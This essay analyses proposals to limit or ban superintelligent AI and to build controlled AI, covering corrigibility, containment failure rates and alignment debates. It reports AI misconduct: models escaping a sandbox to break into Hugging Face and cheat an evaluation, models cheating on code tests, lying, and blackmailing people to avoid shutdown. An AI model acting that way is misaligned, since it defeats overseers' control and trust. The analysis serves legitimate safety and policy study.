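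Schlangen objects that AI already in use has these traits. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concludes that, by this description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current systems. People could dispute whether AI speeds up research "greatly", but the bill covers a system that automates research however small the speed-up. Whether the bill covers current systems matters to anyone who builds or funds them, because Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

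A press release would not bind a court interpreting the law, and the sponsors may be willing to ban some current systems, since they consider the technology dangerous now. But the complaint is right that the list is flawed, because deceiving humans takes little intelligence. A poker program does it whenever it bluffs, and few people regard such a program as a step towards superintelligence. The sponsors' earlier summary suggests a milder approach for some traits. The new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, from advanced systems.

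The trait concerning AI research is the most serious problem for controlled transformative AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. If the ban covers every AI that can speed up AI research, it may also cover the general scientific systems most likely to produce those breakthroughs. Narrow programs like AlphaFold would remain legal, but they alone are unlikely to transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

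Besides the ban, the bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Using a compute threshold this way is more cautious than making it permanent, because the figure only has to work during the pause.

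### How high the ceilings are

The proposals differ most clearly over an AI that is as capable as the top human experts in every field.

| Proposal | What it limits | May developers build an AI as able as top experts in every field? | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | General intelligence, and AIs that improve AIs, can break out or have no known bounds | No | After at least 20 years, with no date for superintelligence |
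| Aguirre's Tool AI | The combination of high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence | Not if it is also highly autonomous | When humanity deliberately decides, once it has the science and institutions |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Goals, with no fixed limit on ability | Yes, if it only explains and predicts | No end date, since it is a design and not a moratorium |
| Plan A | Overall capability, under a shared ceiling that rises in steps | Yes, under guard, by the mid-2030s | In 2040 in the scenario, or later if alignment takes longer |
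| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ability beyond human level, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, and six precursor traits | No, because it could automate AI research | Never for superintelligence; the pause on advanced AI ends when the new department has set its rules |

Bengio's proposal is in the table only for contrast, because it rules out any AI with goals of its own, even one of average ability, and sets no limit on capability. A Scientist AI could be far better than every human at predicting the results of experiments and still comply.

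The last column matters politically. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, and supports a federal agency for AI. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes the bill because its ban would be permanent and apply in only one country.

### A million copies of an expert

Every ability-based ceiling in the table applies to a single system, but software is easy to copy. Suppose Plan A's authorities permit an AI equal to a top researcher, and a data centre runs a million copies at ten times human speed. In a year, the copies would do ten million researcher-years of work. No copy would exceed the ceiling, but together they might be superintelligent even by ControlAI's definition.

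How much they could achieve depends on how well the work divides. Let s be the share of a project that extra copies cannot speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow, and let N be the factor by which they speed up the rest. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If s is 0.1, the factor stays below 10 however large N becomes, so 20 years of research would still take at least two years. If s is 0.01, the factor can approach 100, and the same research might take about ten weeks. The objection is therefore strongest for work done almost entirely on computers, such as mathematics, hacking and parts of AI research. It is weaker in medicine, where the speed of research depends on how quickly patients respond and cells grow.

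Some problems can hardly be split among many workers. A thousand club players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world chess champion, and a million copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Copying a competent AI therefore doesn't necessarily produce the insight of a better one. But enough AI systems working quickly could become unstoppable without superior insight.

Critch and Krueger's definition avoids this gap. They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate, so a million copies can be prepotent when one copy is not. They also count a system that becomes prepotent during use as a new deployment of prepotent AI. On this view, adding computers to a data centre can make a permitted system prepotent without any change to the model.

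The objection holds for ceilings that apply only to individual models. A workable limit would also have to cover how many copies run, how fast they run and whether they can work together. Plan A instead allows the copies and relies on guarded data centres to contain them, so the ceiling on each AI is only one of its safeguards. If the guards and slow connections failed, the AIs that escaped might well be prepotent even though none was smarter than the greatest human minds.

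### Uneven ability

The word "most" in the bill's definition of superintelligence is also hard to apply. In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still does poorly at much other work, especially when the goal is hard to specify. Any overall comparison with humans therefore depends on how much weight each ability is given.

Counting domains is an unreliable way to identify superintelligence because the result depends on how the domains are divided. Suppose that officials divide human cognitive work into 100 domains and find that an AI beats people in 45 of them, including mathematics. The AI is not superintelligent under the bill, which requires it to beat people in most domains. If officials then divide mathematics into 20 branches and the AI beats people in every one, the count becomes 64 out of 119, and the same AI is illegal. The count also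 gives every domain equal weight, although an AI that excelled at hacking and persuasion would be more dangerous than one that excelled at translation and geometry.

Critch and Krueger propose looking at specific sets of abilities that would be enough to threaten human survival. The bill's list of precursor traits and ControlAI's conditions on self-improvement and escape follow the same approach. This lets a regulator set separate limits for separate dangers, so an AI could be as good at geometry as its developers can make it but would have to stay below some level at breaking into computers. But abilities overlap. An AI that is very good at finding errors in software can repair a hospital's systems or attack them.

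Uneven ability also makes it hard to tell how close a system is to superintelligence. An AI might have every ability it needs to escape human control except the ability to carry out a plan over several months. Its average score might look reassuring, but a single improvement, in the next model or in someone's scaffolding, could add the missing ability.

Controlled transformative AI requires systems that are excellent at chemistry or engineering but poor at the skills that would make them unstoppable, such as hacking and manipulating people. If all abilities rose together, an AI good enough to do the work of the best scientists would be equally good at those skills, and an AI able to transform the world would be nearly able to overpower it. Today's models have uneven abilities mostly because some skills are easier to train than others. Developers would have to learn to control which abilities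 stay weak, and to keep them weak while the useful ones improve.

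## How controlling an AI differs from aligning a superintelligence

Even if developers learn to keep an AI's dangerous abilities weak, it still has to carry out people's requests and stop when they tell it to. This goal differs from making a superintelligence trustworthy in five ways.

| | Controlled transformative AI | Aligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What it aims at | The task somebody set, as that person meant it | What is good, including things nobody asked for |
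| How far it may act | Within limits on access, time and ability that people enforce | As far as its own judgement takes it |
| Who corrects it | Its operators or an institution above them, whether or not it agrees | Nobody, unless it accepts the correction |
| How people check success | They compare results with the task and test whether the limits hold | They have to be sure of its aims before they release it |
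| What happens after a mistake | People stop it, repair the damage and change it | The mistake may be permanent |

The table assumes a superintelligence that nobody can restrain. Real projects would mix the two goals, since a controlled AI that constantly worked against its operators would be useless, and anyone building a superintelligence would presumably try to restrain it too. The probability that an AI deliberately oversteps its limits is

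P(it tries) × P(the limits fail, if it tries).

Alignment makes an AI less likely to try to overstep its limits, and control makes an attempt less likely to succeed. If an AI tries in one case out of 100, and its limits stop 99 out of 100 attempts, it succeeds in one case out of 10,000. A superintelligence could get past nearly any limit, so it would succeed in close to one case out of 100 unless its developers improved its aims. This calculation leaves out honest mistakes within the limits, such as ordering the wrong dose of a drug the AI is allowed to order.

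### What was said, what was meant and what is good

Suppose a hospital director tells an AI to reduce deaths in the hospital. The AI could follow this instruction literally by sending dying patients to hospices to die elsewhere. The director presumably meant for it to save patients who would otherwise die of something treatable, without exceeding the budget or making anyone's care worse. The best thing to do may differ from what the director meant, because the same money might save more people if the city spent it on vaccinations, and some patients would rather refuse another operation and die sooner.

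Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls an AI "aligned" if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Other researchers call this intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill, so an AI that misunderstands the director and orders the wrong equipment can still be aligned. The operator's goals also don't have to be good, so an intent-aligned AI would help a director who wanted to falsify the hospital's death figures.

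*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) argues for a similar target because developers would not have to specify human values precisely, and operators could use the AI's own help to keep it aligned as it became smarter. The essay admits that a superintelligence that only wants to follow a person's instructions is worrying to imagine. Such a system is still conceivable, so an AI's goals and its capabilities are separate choices. For example, developers could build a weak AI that tries to do good on its own initiative, or a superintelligent one that waits for instructions.

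Some people would prefer AI with limited aims even if alignment were solved. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *de emphasise alignment emphasise restraint*, warns that well-aligned AI could worsen the concentration of power and lock in one set of values. It questions whether people alive today have the right to decide the whole future, and recommends giving AI agents no far-reaching goals.

### Tasks that come to an end

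The controlled AI in the table resembles an older idea, the task-directed AGI. The article *Task-directed AGI* on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky published much of his alignment work, defines it as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. In Bostrom's terms, it is a genie rather than a sovereign.

In a hospital, a suitable task might be to make sure that, by June, a nurse gets a warning within ten minutes in 95% of cases where a patient shows signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Once the AI reaches 95%, it gains nothing by reaching 99%. Reducing deaths in the hospital is not a task in this sense, because more effort could always prevent a few more.

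Even with this order, an AI that maximises the probability of reaching the target still gains by raising that probability from 99% to 99.99%, perhaps by taking nurses away from other patients to double-check the warnings. Arbital lists the problem of getting an AI not to try too hard as an open one, under the name "mild optimization". The wiki's example is an AI that paints one car pink when asked to, and doesn't cover the universe with pink cars. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) collected research problems of this kind when MIRI was becoming more interested in them.

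Arbital gives several reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A task AGI can ask its user questions before and during the work, and it needs only enough power for the task. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it may be easier than explaining everything that people value. The article says these differences might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

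Limiting an AI's power is hard, as Yudkowsky explains in *Limited AGI*. More resources and intelligence help with almost any task, so developers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire them in many parts of the system. An AI can also often derive a particular skill from more general ones, so it may have a skill that developers left out of its training. Yudkowsky therefore advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, to get a full list of problems, and only then to ask which ones a task AGI avoids. A task AGI also adds a danger, because the people who give it orders are tempted to misuse it the whole time it runs, whereas a sovereign tempts mainly the people who build it.

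In an exchange below the Arbital article, Christiano doubted that constantly consulting people adds much safety. He imagined an AI that occasionally asks its user for instructions and otherwise predicts what the user would say. He argued that asking every time would soon become impractical, especially once people needed AI advice to answer the questions. He also did not expect prediction errors to be catastrophic, because a system that predicts his instructions would be unlikely to predict one that gets him killed.

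Yudkowsky replied that an AI searching hard for plans that people approve of may find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. He would rather ask a cautious AI for a burrito and have it report any large side effects than rely on its predictions of what humans would think of AI burrito-making in the long run. He thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is much harder to build safely than a task AGI. But he also gave some weight to the possibility that nearly all the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to do anything one specifies, and that going on to a sovereign would add only about 1%. If so, controlling a very capable AI is almost as hard as aligning a superintelligence, and controlled AI is easier only to the extent that it is weaker.

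### Accepting correction

Corrigibility usually means that an AI does not resist correction, modification or shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word more broadly, for an AI that helps him find out whether he built the right AI, fix his mistakes, stay informed about what it does, and keep effective control of his resources. Such an AI turns itself off when he presses the off button because that is what he wants, so it needs no special incentives to shut down.

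This kind of safety differs from cutting the power, which works whatever the AI wants. It also differs from the cooperation of an AI that shares its operator's long-term values and accepts correction only because doing so serves those values. Christiano thinks such cooperation is fragile, because a small difference in values could make the AI and its operator opponents.

Christiano's main claim is that corrigibility tends to repair itself. An AI with only a rough understanding of its operator's wishes still predicts that the operator would want it to understand them better, so it helps to improve itself and builds more corrigible successors. On this view, developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

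Yudkowsky fears that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. Christiano rejects this because he expects corrigibility to shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a rule it looks up. But he grants that corrigibility learned from training can fail in unfamiliar situations. This disagreement matters less for a controlled AI, because people can keep the AI below the level of intelligence at which Yudkowsky expects the trouble to start, if they know where that level is.

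Potham (2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, which means the AI would aim only to help a designated person guide and correct it. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who developed the framework behind this proposal, explained in an interview with Wilbin that earlier researchers had usually treated corrigibility as a constraint on some other goal, such as improving the world, and that goal gave the AI a reason to resist shutdown. According to the interview, however, almost no empirical work has followed, neither benchmarks nor training runs.

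Corrigibility also requires somebody to decide whose corrections count. One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that an AI enforcing an agreement between two parties can't let either of them correct it. Someone suggested in reply that a court could correct it. An international agreement on AI limits would face this problem if it used AI for inspections, because neither the United States nor China would accept an inspector that the other could reprogram.

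### One request and three systems

Suppose that 400 patients die in a hospital each year, and the director asks a tool that only reports options how to reduce that number. The tool predicts that moving dying patients to hospices would cut recorded deaths by 120 but save nobody, that earlier sepsis warnings would save 30 people, and that more nurses at night would save 20. If the tool sorts the options by recorded deaths, the hospice plan comes first, but a competent director will see that it saves nobody. The director can instead try the sepsis warnings on one ward and drop them if they don't help. This works only if the tool's predictions are roughly accurate and its descriptions honest, and if the director has enough time and knowledge to reject bad advice.

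This gets harder when the tool's reports go beyond its readers' expertise. People can still safely use advice they could not have produced, as long as checking it is much easier than finding it. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors reach about 20% at most. Few doctors could work out such a diagnosis themselves, but they can often order a test to confirm it or rule it out. No such test exists for a hospital's ten-year plan.

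An agent that follows instructions would carry out the director's request by changing the staff schedule, ordering blood tests and paging nurses. It has to work out what the director meant before it acts, and ask when it isn't sure. The hospital has to set limits, such as allowing the agent to order a blood test but not change a prescription. If the agent learns that another hospital's records would help it catch ten more cases a year, but it has no permission to read them, it has to ask for permission and not read them without it. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because breaking the limit would serve the goal the director gave it.

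Somebody also has to notice the agent's mistakes. If it sends nurses 200 warnings a night and they start ignoring them, more patients may die. Once staff notice the problem, they can switch the agent off and return to the old schedule, as long as they still know how to run the hospital without it. This can prevent further harm, though some patients may already have been harmed.

An aligned superintelligence would treat the request as evidence of what people care about. It might cure the patients' diseases, or it might refuse and explain that the money would do more good elsewhere. The director could not tell a wise refusal from a malfunction, so the outcome depends on the system's aims. It has to correctly weigh a child's life against an old person's, and longer life against a patient's wish to stop treatment. It also has to keep the right aims while it learns and builds successors, and its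 developers have to know that it will do all of this before they give up the power to stop it. If it valued long life slightly too much relative to consent, it might permanently abolish the right to refuse treatment everywhere.

The superintelligence's one advantage over the tool and the agent is that it would refuse to help a director who wanted to hide deaths. The other two would help unless somebody had given them a rule against it, because a controlled AI is only as good as the people who control it.

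### Guarantees

Hospital staff could trust the agent's limits more if they knew how often those limits would fail. Aguirre's guaranteed control, which leaves the important decisions to people, therefore requires a failure probability for every limit and a reason to believe it. In *Keep The Future Human*, he models this on safety-critical engineering, where manufacturers calculate and publish figures such as the average time between failures and defend them in a written safety case.

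The number has to be very small, because AI agents act so often. Suppose that the hospital's agent takes 1,000 actions a day and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a limit. Over a year, with p as the chance per action and n as the number of actions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 31%.

If 100 hospitals use the same agent, they should expect about 36 violations a year.

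Tests alone can hardly establish a figure this low. To be 95% confident that the chance of a violation per action is below p, a developer needs about 3/p tests in a row without a violation, or three million in this example. The tests also have to resemble real use. They don't if the agent can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result, and they may not if real use includes situations nobody thought to test. Aguirre therefore asks for a reason why violations are unlikely, as well as a number. One such reason is that the agent has no network connection, and he hopes mathematical proofs about software will provide stronger ones.

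Aguirre himself is unsure whether people can manage powerful tools; his answer is "a clear...maybe". He thinks they probably can if the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of early 2025, but the leading models are now well past that level. He also wrote that most AI systems of the time kept people centrally involved in their work, which is less true of agents that work for hours before anyone looks at the result.

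### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft wants to combine human control with superhuman ability. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He says such a system would be subordinate to people, have restrictions on its autonomy, and tend to specialise in one field, such as medicine or clean energy. A system that is far better than doctors at diagnosis but can do little else is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition or ControlAI's. It would meet Aguirre's definition of a tool if Microsoft could guarantee its limits.

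Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that will teach them, get things done for them and support them emotionally. Such a system has to be general, so its safety can't come from specialisation and would have to come mostly from limits on its autonomy. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system that keeps getting smarter than they are, and they would have to keep doing it forever.

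A month later Suleyman told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025) that the company would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us". The pledge will mean little until Microsoft says how it would recognise such a system. In 2026 he began to use the word "superintelligence" much more loosely. Data Phoenix quotes him as saying it is really about whether models deliver "product value" to businesses.

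The company set out a more detailed position in September 2026, in the draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Its single overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). Models must not help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. The draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it,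 a rule that the hospital agent would need when it could not read another hospital's records.

Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models. Woollacott reports that the company planned to revise it after a public consultation and then apply it to models from 2027 onwards. Training with such a code can only make a model's attempts to overstep its limits rarer. To stop the attempts that still happen, Microsoft would need barriers, monitoring and a working off switch. The draft predicts that superintelligent AI will surpass people at most tasks within the next decade, and calls "containing, controlling, and aligning" it one of humanity's greatest challenges, as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

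### Whether today's systems stay within their limits

The plan to build controlled AI before superintelligence assumes that developers can control the weaker systems. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that OpenAI failed to control two of its models in July 2026, when they escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation.

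A controlled AI has to stay within its limits whatever its aim is, even if that aim is as modest as cheating on a test rather than seizing power. These models got past their limits even though they were not superintelligent.

Woollacott reports that when Microsoft published its draft code, it cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as proof that there was no time to waste. Hürriyet Daily News describes the campaigns as carried out with the help of AI agents, which leaves open how much people directed them. An agent that hacks because its user tells it to is being misused. The OpenAI models are better evidence about control because they broke out of an environment meant to contain them.

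They were also taking a cybersecurity test, which gave them a reason to break in that an agent doing office work would rarely have. The incident shows that isolation can fail against current models, but not how often it does.

To estimate how often a model would break its limits, a developer could deliberately weaken a test environment and count how often the model takes something from outside it. Suppose it does so in 2% of its jobs. This measures how often the model oversteps when overstepping is easy, but it doesn't measure how often a proper barrier would stop it. If the barrier stopped 99 out of 100 attempts, the model would break its limits in one job out of 5,000. At 50 jobs a day, that would happen about once every 100 days.

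Even a long record without a catastrophe would not prove that the safeguards work, because the models may have been too weak to cause one. Weakness would offer much less protection with an AI powerful enough to transform the world, so safety would depend more on the safeguards. Days before Microsoft published its code, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to deliberately slow down, according to Hürriyet Daily News. If abilities rise slowly, developers have more time to find failures like the one in July and repair the barriers while models that get past them can still do only limited damage.

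## The argument for building controlled AI first

Amodei asked AI companies to slow down. Proponents of controlled AI want them to stop at a chosen level of ability and stay there for years. Put together from ControlAI, Aguirre and Plan A, the argument has seven premises:

1. Nobody can yet align or control a superintelligence.
2. If a superintelligence escaped human control, people could not undo the failure.
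3. People can control AI systems of limited ability.
4. Such systems can deliver much of the benefit that people want from AI.
5. Waiting costs less than the risk it removes.
6. The extra time, and the controlled systems themselves, will help to make superintelligence safe later.
7. Governments can hold AI at this level for as long as the wait lasts.

Therefore humanity should build controlled AI first and put off superintelligence.

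Delaying superintelligence makes little sense if somebody already knows how to make it safe, if people could repair their mistakes with it, if waiting does more harm than good, or if no government can enforce the delay. The conclusion therefore needs premises 1, 2, 5 and 7. It also needs premise 3, because if people can't control even limited systems, the same reasoning implies that they should stop at something weaker.

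The argument depends less on premise 4, about benefits. If limited systems turned out to be of little use, superintelligence would be just as dangerous and waiting might still be right, though it would mean giving up more benefits and fewer people would accept it.

The argument needs premise 6 only if people intend to build superintelligence eventually, as Plan A proposes. If researchers learned nothing from a decade's delay, building it in 2040 would be as risky as building it in 2030.

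The argument also requires that the same systems be weak enough to control and strong enough to be worth having. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, assumes something similar when it proposes to halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications. OpenAI's escaped models are a reason to doubt that every current system is weak enough to control.

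### Can anyone align or control a superintelligence?

Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not meaningfully control a superintelligence. By meaningful control he means that people can understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. If a superintelligence opposed its operators, he expects they would lose to a faster and better strategist, regardless of the restrictions they started with. Even if it wished them well, he argues, the gap in speed and complexity would make their control impossible or meaningless.

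He illustrates the gap with a chief executive who experiences time at 1/50th the rate of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Her staff can't stop for weeks whenever they need a signature. Jack Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 435* that they develop well-meaning ways to work around her, until the company has moved most decisions to people who can make them in time. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company trying to build very powerful AI, finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

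In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), Aguirre imagines somebody who thinks a thousand times faster than their boss and has orders to invent a fusion reactor. If the inventor asks whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, and the boss takes ten minutes to answer, the wait feels like a week, so the inventor will probably just decide. Aguirre thinks people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors.

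These examples show convincingly that people could not supervise a superintelligence decision by decision. They are less convincing about fixed limits, because slow people can still keep a fast machine in a room without a network connection, run it at a hundredth of its speed, or make it halt after every step. Each of these measures removes much of what makes a superintelligence valuable, and a company that adopted them would fall behind one that did not. Aguirre also argues that competition and the pressure to delegate undermine whatever controls developers put in place, so an agreement that ended the race would weaken part of his case. He allows that developers might keep control by building systems with mathematically proven properties and expanding their abilities very gradually, though this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities.

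None of this shows that alignment is unachievable. Aguirre himself says that parents keep their children safe without being under the children's control, and he thinks a superintelligence will probably have to be aligned for people to survive it. The optimists have better evidence on alignment.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, set out much of this argument in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He had been getting nervous in early 2025. Companies had begun to train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, and the resulting models included one that cheated on tests of its code and another that lied a lot. Most of the models he mentions would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. By the end of the year, the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all behaved better on the measure he trusts most, an automated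 audit. In such an audit, one AI agent tries to draw the model into misbehaving by putting it in a tempting situation, such as one where it will soon be shut down unless humans come to harm. A separate model then judges what happened. Anthropic reduced one family of failures to essentially zero with some extra training data and a change to the rewards.

Leike also argues that people could leave the task of aligning a superintelligence to a model, provided it is as good as they are at alignment research and they can trust it to do that research well. Because the model would work at about the human level and in their own field, they could still read and understand what it did. If humans could in principle work out how to align a superintelligence, so could this model.

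This is probably the strongest optimistic reply, and it concedes the premise. Leike writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can understand what today's models produce. With a model whose actions nobody understands, they would be trying to raise a score they could neither inspect nor fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that much of the current approach starts to break down once models are far beyond humans. Despite its title, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, rates most current models as pretty well aligned. The essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* expresses the more confident belief that developers can build AIs,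 including superintelligent ones, that follow the words and intent of instructions, but it explicitly leaves that belief undefended.

So the first premise was true in December 2026, but people disagree about how long it will stay true. If Leike's automated researchers work, a few careful years might be enough, and much of a 20-year wait would be unnecessary. But even 20 years might be too short if they learn to produce alignment research that only looks good. Audit scores aren't enough to tell which will happen: six months after Leike praised the progress of OpenAI's models along with Anthropic's, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

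### Could people recover from a failure?

When a bridge collapses or a power plant fails, engineers can examine the wreck and build the next one better, because most people were not nearby and the wreck is inert.

A superintelligence could take away both advantages. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the "blast radius" of technology grows as civilisation builds bigger things, until one or two careless actors can harm everyone. That is why nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard, and few people complain about the loss of freedom. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a crashed plane or a melted reactor does passive damage, however terrible, while an AI that wants to keep its power would actively work against the people trying to repair the damage. He expects less trouble from systems that do not seek power, since they can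 do only as much harm as their existing power allows.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough, rejects this view. According to Transformer, he considers alignment much easier than people expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will suddenly be strong enough to overpower everyone, because models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far improved very smoothly from one to the next. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models on a small scale to test remedies. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress, because he was impressed by how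 models had turned out.

Garriga-Alonso is right that most failures will be survivable, but the failures people can learn from may differ from the one they can't survive. Suppose developers find and repair faults in ten successive models, each a little stronger than the last, and the eleventh is the first that would succeed if it tried to take control. A model that wanted power and understood its position would have had no reason to try earlier, so the ten repairs reveal little about what the eleventh will do. Smooth progress does not remove this threshold, and it makes the threshold harder to notice. Amodei, whom Transformer also quotes, expects problems particularly around the point where AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding what they do.

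It would help if many AIs of similar strength, run by different people, could stop any one that misbehaved. Garriga-Alonso's position depends on this balance lasting. It would not last if one company's AI began to improve itself much faster than the others, and Leike writes that recursive self-improvement has already begun and might leave little time. The balance also would not help if the AIs cooperated against people.

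The chance to learn from small failures is a reason to move slowly. Developers who raise abilities in steps, and wait at each step until they have found the faults, learn more for the same amount of risk than developers who hurry. Plan A's rising ceiling would work this way. Someone who accepts everything Garriga-Alonso says about retries could still want to move slowly in order to get more of them.

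### How much of the benefit can limited systems deliver?

Aguirre thinks people might lose "surprisingly little" by using only tools. In Keep The Future Human, he argues that society has barely begun to use the AI it has. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models no larger than GPT-4 could still power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them. Aguirre also thinks science doesn't need artificial scientists, because the world already has nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, and better tools would make them more productive.

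His best evidence comes from narrow systems. AlphaFold made rapid progress on a problem that people had struggled with for decades, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. More recently, Google DeepMind's weather model has beaten leading conventional models at predicting hurricane tracks, and it needs no goals, internet access or ability to do anyone's job.

Both problems suit a narrow system unusually well because its predictions can be checked. Biologists could compare predictions with a large collection of known protein structures, and forecasters can compare theirs with the path each hurricane took. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that building narrow AI is more or less a solved problem wherever developers can find the right measure of success. Much valuable work has no such measure. After AlphaFold predicts a structure, somebody still has to decide which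 protein to target, design a compound, notice when an odd lab result matters, and run the trials.

Software is the clearest case of work that has gone to general agents. At the beginning of 2025, people on Leike's team wrote most of their research code by hand. A year later Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard experiments mostly by itself, and did most of the reading of transcripts to see how other models had behaved. In an informal poll Leike reports, the team's managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. That is a lot for tools that had existed for a year or two, but it is far from the whole staff, and AI is unusually useful in this field. The agents have improved since, so the same managers would probably give up more now.

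Some jobs that look narrow also require general knowledge. Driving is a single task, but Aguirre concedes that a self-driving car needs broad knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for public roads. He also doubts that anyone could train an AI to write good poetry that couldn't also write essays.

Aguirre can make these concessions because the tools he would permit go well beyond AlphaFold. They include general systems at about the human level, and very intelligent general systems that only answer questions. Developers might, for example, use half of their permitted computing power on a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in one field. Such a system could read the medical literature, propose a compound and explain an odd result, while people decided what to do next, but it could not keep working for a month without them. The main losses from Aguirre's limits are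 therefore speed and work that nobody is available to supervise.

That could even be an advantage for wages. Aguirre cites models by the economist Anton Korinek and his collaborators in which automating more parts of people's jobs raises both productivity and pay, up to a point. Past that point, productivity keeps rising but pay collapses, because AI replaces workers altogether. Aguirre hopes that staying below it would bring "the productivity without the vanished human wages". He still expects huge displacement of labour over a period of years. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, so he evidently doubts that the limits would keep most people in work.

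The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, tried to describe such a society in more detail in *The Tool AI Pathway*, a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers set in 2035. In it, people have scaled up powerful, controllable systems with limited agency and gained many of the benefits that others expect from AGI. The systems assist people and do not act autonomously. Poverty remains a problem, but public funds own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens so that they have an income from capital when their labour earns less.

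Petrini and Erkers developed the scenario through interviews and feedback with 13 people, including Korinek and Aguirre, and write that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred this kind of future, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader of the announcement, because only one of 39 votes in his own survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had gone to banning AI agents. Someone from the project replied that people had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that kept open the option of building AGI when society was better prepared. The answers might have been very different if the interviewers had asked about a permanent arrangement.

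The scenario makes Aguirre's claim concrete but can't confirm it, because its authors chose the conditions under which the claim would come true. However, they turned the scenario's milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, where other people can estimate how likely each one is.

Plan A promises far larger benefits. In its scenario, AIs at the level of top human geniuses bring economic growth of tens or even hundreds of percent a year. Astral Codex Ten sums up the choice as cancer cures in 2035 or "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033". People who wait for the cures seem to give up hardly anything. But ControlAI would forbid genius-level AIs, so a proponent can't promise Plan A's growth while also accepting ControlAI's limits. Aguirre would allow such AIs only with low autonomy.

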